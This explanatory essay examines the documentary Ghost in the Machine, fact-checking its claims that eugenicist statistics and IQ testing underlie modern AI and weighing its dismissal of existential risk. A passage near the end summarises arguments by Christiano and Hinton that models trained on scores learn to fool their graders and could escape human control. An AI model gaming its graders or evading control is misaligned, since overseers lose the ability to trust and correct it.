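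Veatch gets angry when people compare the two films. She told O'Sullivan that the difference was between "being in the pocket of Big Tech" and having an independent voice, and on the podcast she said "tech bros" had created, funded and promoted the other film. Bender, who appears in both, called Veatch's the better film. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who also appears in both, publicly rejected *The AI Doc*, saying its makers had used critics such as her "like chocolate chips".

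*The AI Doc* had far better distribution. Veatch does not give enough support for her claim about who funded it. The executives gave interviews for the film, but that does not show they paid for it, and its distributors are film companies, not AI developers.

Roher and Tyrell don't answer her in O'Sullivan's article. The closest thing to their side is a second-hand account from the podcast's host, Alix Dunn. Dunn said they had told a magazine that, to reach the executives, they first interviewed people they thought the executives liked, and that the companies' press offices, pleased with the work, then got in touch. Dunn had advised Veatch on data centres and considers *The AI Doc* propaganda, so this account is hardly neutral. If it is accurate, it suggests that the directors got their access partly by not alarming the companies, though it doesn't show that the companies controlled the film.

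Veatch says this has happened to her before. She told the podcast that "the social network" came along after *Love Child* and captured its subject. She probably meant *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary featuring former technology insiders, because David Fincher's drama *The Social Network* came out in 2010, four years before *Love Child*. *The Social Dilemma* reached a much larger audience than *Love Child*, but it came out six years later.

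## What does Ghost in the Machine argue, and how well do her claims about AI hold up?

*Ghost in the Machine* opens with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within a day its posts praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust. Microsoft shut it down and blamed a coordinated attack by some users, according to Black Agenda Report's *Exorcising AI* (2026). Veatch looks for a deeper cause in Victorian England. Over eight chapters she argues that the people who shaped statistics, intelligence testing and Silicon Valley believed in ranking human beings, and that the AI industry inherited this belief along with their tools.

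### From Galton to the data centre

Veatch told The Stranger that mathematics is one of two tracks running from the late Victorian period to the present. Galton and his protégé Karl Pearson developed new statistical methods to measure differences between people and show that heredity explained them. *“Ghost in the Machine” Is a Documentary* (Adams, 2026) quotes an interviewee in the film, Ezekiel Dixon-Román, who says many of these models "emerged specifically out of eugenics". Some of these methods are now foundations of machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following a programmer's rules.

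The other track is the idea that intelligence is a single thing that a test can measure. The psychologist Charles Spearman called it the "g factor", for general intelligence. This matters for AI because, as Ms. Magazine's *The Masculinist and Eugenicist Origins of AI Are Writ Large* (2026) points out, nobody can say that a machine has reached human-level intelligence without some way of measuring intelligence, and the familiar measures have a history in eugenics. American states used the same ideas to justify sterilising people they called "feeble minded". Nazi Germany borrowed from the American laws and sterilised almost 400,000 people, according to Film Threat's *Ghost in the Machine* (Gibson, 2026).

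The film's account moves to California with William Shockley, who co-invented the transistor, started a semiconductor company in what became Silicon Valley, and later taught at Stanford. The film includes a television interview in which he proposes a "voluntary sterilization bonus plan", which would have paid people with low IQ scores to be sterilised. He also warned of "dysgenics", his word for a supposed genetic decline caused by the wrong people having children.

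The film also includes archive footage of the computer scientist John McCarthy explaining that he and his colleagues needed a name for their work when they were looking for money. Veatch concludes that "artificial intelligence" has always been a marketing term. She told Filmmaker Magazine that superintelligence, when examined, turns into "pseudoscience and fantasy".

In her view, the fantasy is useful to the companies because it hides how their products work. The later chapters cover the people who label data and moderate content in Kenya, and the neighbours of Elon Musk's data centre in Memphis. Richard Mathenge, one of the Kenyan interviewees, directed the footage from Kenya, according to the credits on PBS's page. The Kenyan scenes upset Veatch's father, who did the sound, the most, because nobody had told the workers what their work was for, according to The Utah Review's *A robust intellectually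 curious inquiry into the Not AI motif* (2026).

### What reviewers made of it

Most reviewers sided with her. In an early count on Rotten Tomatoes, 83 percent of 12 reviews were positive. TheWrap's *‘Ghost in the Machine’ Review* (2026) called the film a "radical, necessary Molotov cocktail", and even the lukewarm reviewers tended to admire the history. Giannini (2026), in *‘Ghost In The Machine’ Review*, gave the film six out of ten but thought the chapters on intelligence testing could have filled the whole running time. The critic at In Review Online found the first hour "robust and compelling" and the rest increasingly sloppy.

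Several sympathetic critics missed an opposing voice. The reviewer in ScreenAnarchy's *GHOST IN THE MACHINE, A Must-See AI Primer* (2026) thought one would have helped, even if it was easy to debunk. Engadget's *Sundance doc 'Ghost in the Machine' draws a damning line* warned that, because Veatch leaves no room for AI's possible benefits, its supporters could dismiss the film as a hit-job. They also found it tiring. (The version released in British cinemas ran 96 minutes, 14 fewer than at Sundance.)

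Veatch's use of AI images also bothered reviewers. In the most damaging example, In Review Online's critic spotted an evidently AI-generated hand holding a wine glass under the label "Not AI".

The harshest review, InSession Film's *‘Ghost in the Machine’ is Already Behind the Times* (2026), gave the film a D+. Its critic accepted the research but thought the subject had moved too fast for Veatch. The government memes near the end were over a year old, and other films had already covered the environmental damage. Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, replied that historical context "does not expire" when the industry changes its marketing. Bender appears in the film, so she is not a neutral judge, but she is right about the history of Galton and Shockley. Her argument doesn't apply to Veatch's statements about what AI can do, which can quickly go out of date.

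### Did eugenicists invent the mathematics?

Eugenicists invented some of the statistical methods used in machine learning. Galton worked out regression and correlation while studying heredity in sweet peas and in the heights of parents and children. Pearson gave the correlation coefficient its standard form, devised the chi-squared test, and in 1901 described what became principal component analysis, a way of simplifying data that programmers still use. He was also the first Galton Professor of Eugenics at University College London. His successor in that chair, Ronald Fisher, published an early method for sorting things into classes in the *Annals of Eugenics* in 1936. Students of machine learning still practise on the flower measurements in that paper.

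Logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, is a poor example, though. Pulliam-Moore credits it to Pearson, but Cramer's history, *The Origins of Logistic Regression* (2002), starts with Pierre-François Verhulst, a Belgian who studied population growth in the 1830s and 1840s. Joseph Berkson developed the statistical model in the 1940s, and David Cox gave it much of its modern form in 1958, 22 years after Pearson's death. Pearson has a looser connection to it through Raymond Pearl, who had studied with him and helped revive Verhulst's curve in 1920. The Verge has corrected "logical regression" to "logistic regression" in the article, but the article still credits Pearson.

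Veatch told The Stranger that the eugenicists' statistics "is now the math we have for machine learning". That leaves out a great deal of the math. Chatbots and video generators are neural networks, which developers train by adjusting millions or billions of numbers in small steps to reduce errors. The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy proposed the basic procedure, gradient descent, in 1847 for use in astronomy. The rest of the math comes largely from calculus, linear algebra and probability theory, much of it older than Galton's work.

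She also mixes up two ideas when she says AI is always "finding the middle" and calls this both regression to the mean and model collapse. Regression to the mean is Galton's observation that very tall parents tend to have children closer to average height. Model collapse is the decline in quality that occurs when developers keep training models on the output of earlier ones.

The history of intelligence testing needs a similar correction. Alfred Binet devised the first practical test in France in 1905 to find schoolchildren who needed extra help, and he rejected the idea that it measured a fixed, inborn quantity. American eugenicists then took over the test, including Lewis Terman, who published the Stanford version in 1916.

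Still, the connection between this tradition and modern AI is sometimes direct. Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) that GPT-4 showed early signs of general intelligence. They took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement that 52 academics published to defend the science behind *The Bell Curve*, a notorious book on race and IQ. This is better evidence for Veatch than anything about logistic regression, because it shows AI researchers using the definition in this century. But it doesn't show that GPT-4 depends on the definition, since its developers could have built the same system without it.

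The Shockley link is weaker than it looks. His best engineers left in 1957 because they could not stand working for him, and they founded the company that gave rise to much of Silicon Valley. His public campaign about race and IQ came in the 1960s. Engadget's reviewer suggests that Shockley's thinking could have influenced McCarthy, but McCarthy named the field of AI in 1955 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, eight years before Shockley became a Stanford professor.

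### Is "artificial intelligence" a marketing term?

McCarthy did use the phrase to ask for money, in a proposal to the Rockefeller Foundation dated 31 August 1955 for a summer study at Dartmouth the following year. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence* (1994) dates the term to 1956, as Pulliam-Moore does. But in a book review quoted in Syscoi's *John McCarthy and the ‘AI’ schism from ‘cybernetics’* (2024), McCarthy wrote that one of his reasons for choosing it was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'", the study of control and feedback. He thought its focus on analogue feedback was misguided, and he didn't want to have to either accept its founder, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or argue with him.

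He gave a third reason in the 1973 television debate from which Veatch takes her footage. He and Claude Shannon had earlier collected papers under the duller title *Automata Studies*, and were disappointed when most contributors wrote about automata. For the summer study, he decided to name his goal, which was human-level intelligence. He could have wanted funding and still meant what he wrote in the application.

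Veatch told Pulliam-Moore that the phrase "artificial intelligence" "doesn't mean anything". In 1955 it did have a meaning. *What Was Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) quotes the original conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Her complaint is fairer about how companies use the term now, for everything from chatbots to software that scores job applicants.

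### Does the history condemn the technology?

Even if every historical link the film draws held, a method's ugly past "does not inherently doom the result", as POV Magazine's *Ghost in the Machine Review* (2026) points out. Medical researchers use Pearson's chi-squared test every day. His tools also work well for finding discrimination. When Sun and colleagues measured Sora's racial bias, they expressed it as an effect size, which relies on the standard deviation, a term Pearson also coined.

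Pulliam-Moore's article contains a better defence of the film. He accepts that models pick up bigotry from their training data, but thinks the history explains why the companies care so little about it. If the founders of a field treated ranking people as neutral science, their successors may not notice when a product does the same. This is plausible, but Veatch's own experience suggests a simpler explanation, which is that a company with a deadline can ignore a fault whatever the founders of its field believed. She told Computer Says Maybe that when she wrote to OpenAI about the whitened portraits, the answer was that the company was launching a product.

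Dan McQuillan goes further, telling Goldsmiths that the link to eugenics "is not metaphorical" because both eugenicists and AI companies turn people into data, sort them and present unequal treatment as science. That describes some systems well, such as software that predicts who will commit a crime or cheat on benefits, but it is a stretch for a program that makes videos or checks code. Veatch calls all of these systems "AI", though she says the term is too vague to use.

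### Can a machine think, and does it matter?

Veatch has said repeatedly that machines cannot think. She made the most interesting version of this argument in The Utah Review, where she said that people changed the meaning of "thinking" to something "more output based, more measurable", and so more like what a computer does. She links this change to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on thinking machines, which the philosopher Gilbert Ryle published as editor of the journal *Mind*.

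Her title comes from a phrase Ryle used to mock the belief that a hidden inner mind causes intelligent behaviour. He thought that acting intelligently did not require a separate act in the head alongside the one in the world. He is an awkward ally for Veatch, because anyone who agrees with him will find it harder to insist that a machine that behaves intelligently isn't really thinking.

Her other claims are easier to test. In March 2026 she told Computer Says Maybe that generative AI "adds no value" and doesn't raise productivity, and that studies were confirming this. She was mostly talking about filmmaking, but two months later in The Stranger she said nothing good comes from the technology. She predicted that by 2027 people would look back on the AI obsession of 2024 and 2025 and "giggle".

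Some evidence from 2025 did support her. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study by the research group METR, tested 16 programmers on real tasks in projects they knew well. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The study also makes her advice that "you can just know" AI's value by using it doubtful, since those programmers used it and misjudged its effect on their speed.

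By late 2026 her general claim was no longer tenable. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

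Gibson takes from the film the idea that a language model "doesn't generate new thoughts" and only produces answers from its training data. Whatever we call the process, Claude could not have copied this proof, because nobody had written it down before.

Mathematics might be a special case, because a computer can check the answers. Mazeika and colleagues tested more ordinary work in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5 percent in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 on the same index in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 still fell short on most projects, but a technology with no value would not have improved that much.

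None of this shows that Claude thinks in the sense Veatch cares about. A proof is an output, and she objects to judging thought by outputs. She is entitled to that position, but if no performance can count as thinking, then the claim that machines can't think implies nothing about what they will be able to do, though Veatch uses it as if it did. Superintelligence is a matter of performance, so a machine could reach it without any inner life.

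There is good evidence for the harms in her later chapters, and the results do not count against it. Perrigo (2023) reported in Time's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic* that a contractor's staff read descriptions of abuse and violence for between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimated that data centres used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, and projected that they would use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. If anything, useful AI makes these problems worse, because people will want more of it.

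### Is existential risk "manufactured"?

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Veatch told Filmmaker Magazine that the crisis over this risk "is manufactured", and that "doomers" who fear superintelligence and "boomers" who welcome it are two sides of the same coin. On the podcast she complained that the "existential folks" get the funding and have "such a loud microphone". She called their movement toothless. After the television broadcast, a supporter similarly argued in Creative Good's *Ghost in the Machine shows what we're fighting against* (2026) that the companies talk about extinction because they need to keep the AI bubble inflated.

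Companies benefit when people believe their products are immensely powerful, but that can't be the whole explanation for the warnings about AI, because some of the people giving them don't sell the products. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told the same audience that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

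Christiano's argument is about how developers train models, which is by rewarding high scores. A model can get a high score by doing what people want or by fooling the grader, and models are learning to fool the grader. As they become more capable, the cheating becomes harder to catch and could do more damage. The argument doesn't require a machine that is godlike or that thinks in Veatch's sense. Other researchers think three years is far too soon, and an expert's alarm isn't proof. But Veatch can't answer an argument about training by pointing to Pearson.

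Her separate claim about distraction could be true even if the risk is real. Hoes and Gilardi tested part of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Every group was more concerned about the present harms than about catastrophe.

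That is fairly strong evidence against the idea that the public can only worry about one thing. Veatch's claim is closer to saying that talk of extinction takes up airtime, grants or politicians' attention that would otherwise go to data workers, and the evidence doesn't settle that. She gives no figures for the funding. Critics of AI's present harms have backers too, including the Ford Foundation, whose documentary fund supported her film.

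### What she wants people to do

Veatch's answer is to refuse AI, a choice she sees as both political and personal. In the film's closing question, the philosopher Johnathan Flowers asks why anything needs AI, and he tells viewers to turn it down when there is no good answer. Giannini noticed no call to action, and the critic at Film Review Daily found the ending "short and belated" after so much bad news.

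She is more specific in interviews. She told The Stranger that she is asking the makers of her editing software for a way to guarantee that a piece of work was made without AI, and that AI features should be off by default so users don't have to hunt for a way to disable them. She also wants people to do more computing on their own machines. In an interview with Stiff, she recommended finding out where local water and power come from, joining local resistance to data centres, and "doing the cringe", by which she means forming real communities, even if only for gardening or pet-walking.

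Much of this holds up even though her forecasts failed. A person can refuse a useful tool because of how a company made it, as people do with cheap clothes, and it is reasonable to want an off switch in any software. It is much riskier to rely on her prediction that in five years not using AI will put people at the top of their field. That may happen for some artists if audiences come to prize handmade work, but a freelancer whose clients can already have AI do two in five projects acceptably should not count on it.

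She is also inconsistent about politics. On the podcast she said that calling a senator would have no impact, but she named planning law for data centres and data sovereignty as the real problems, and both are matters for legislators. She might also find allies on these issues, since people who fear superintelligence and people who think it is a fantasy can both oppose the same data centre at a planning meeting. Veatch said she used to want a "big tent" for everyone with doubts about AI, and wished she still could.
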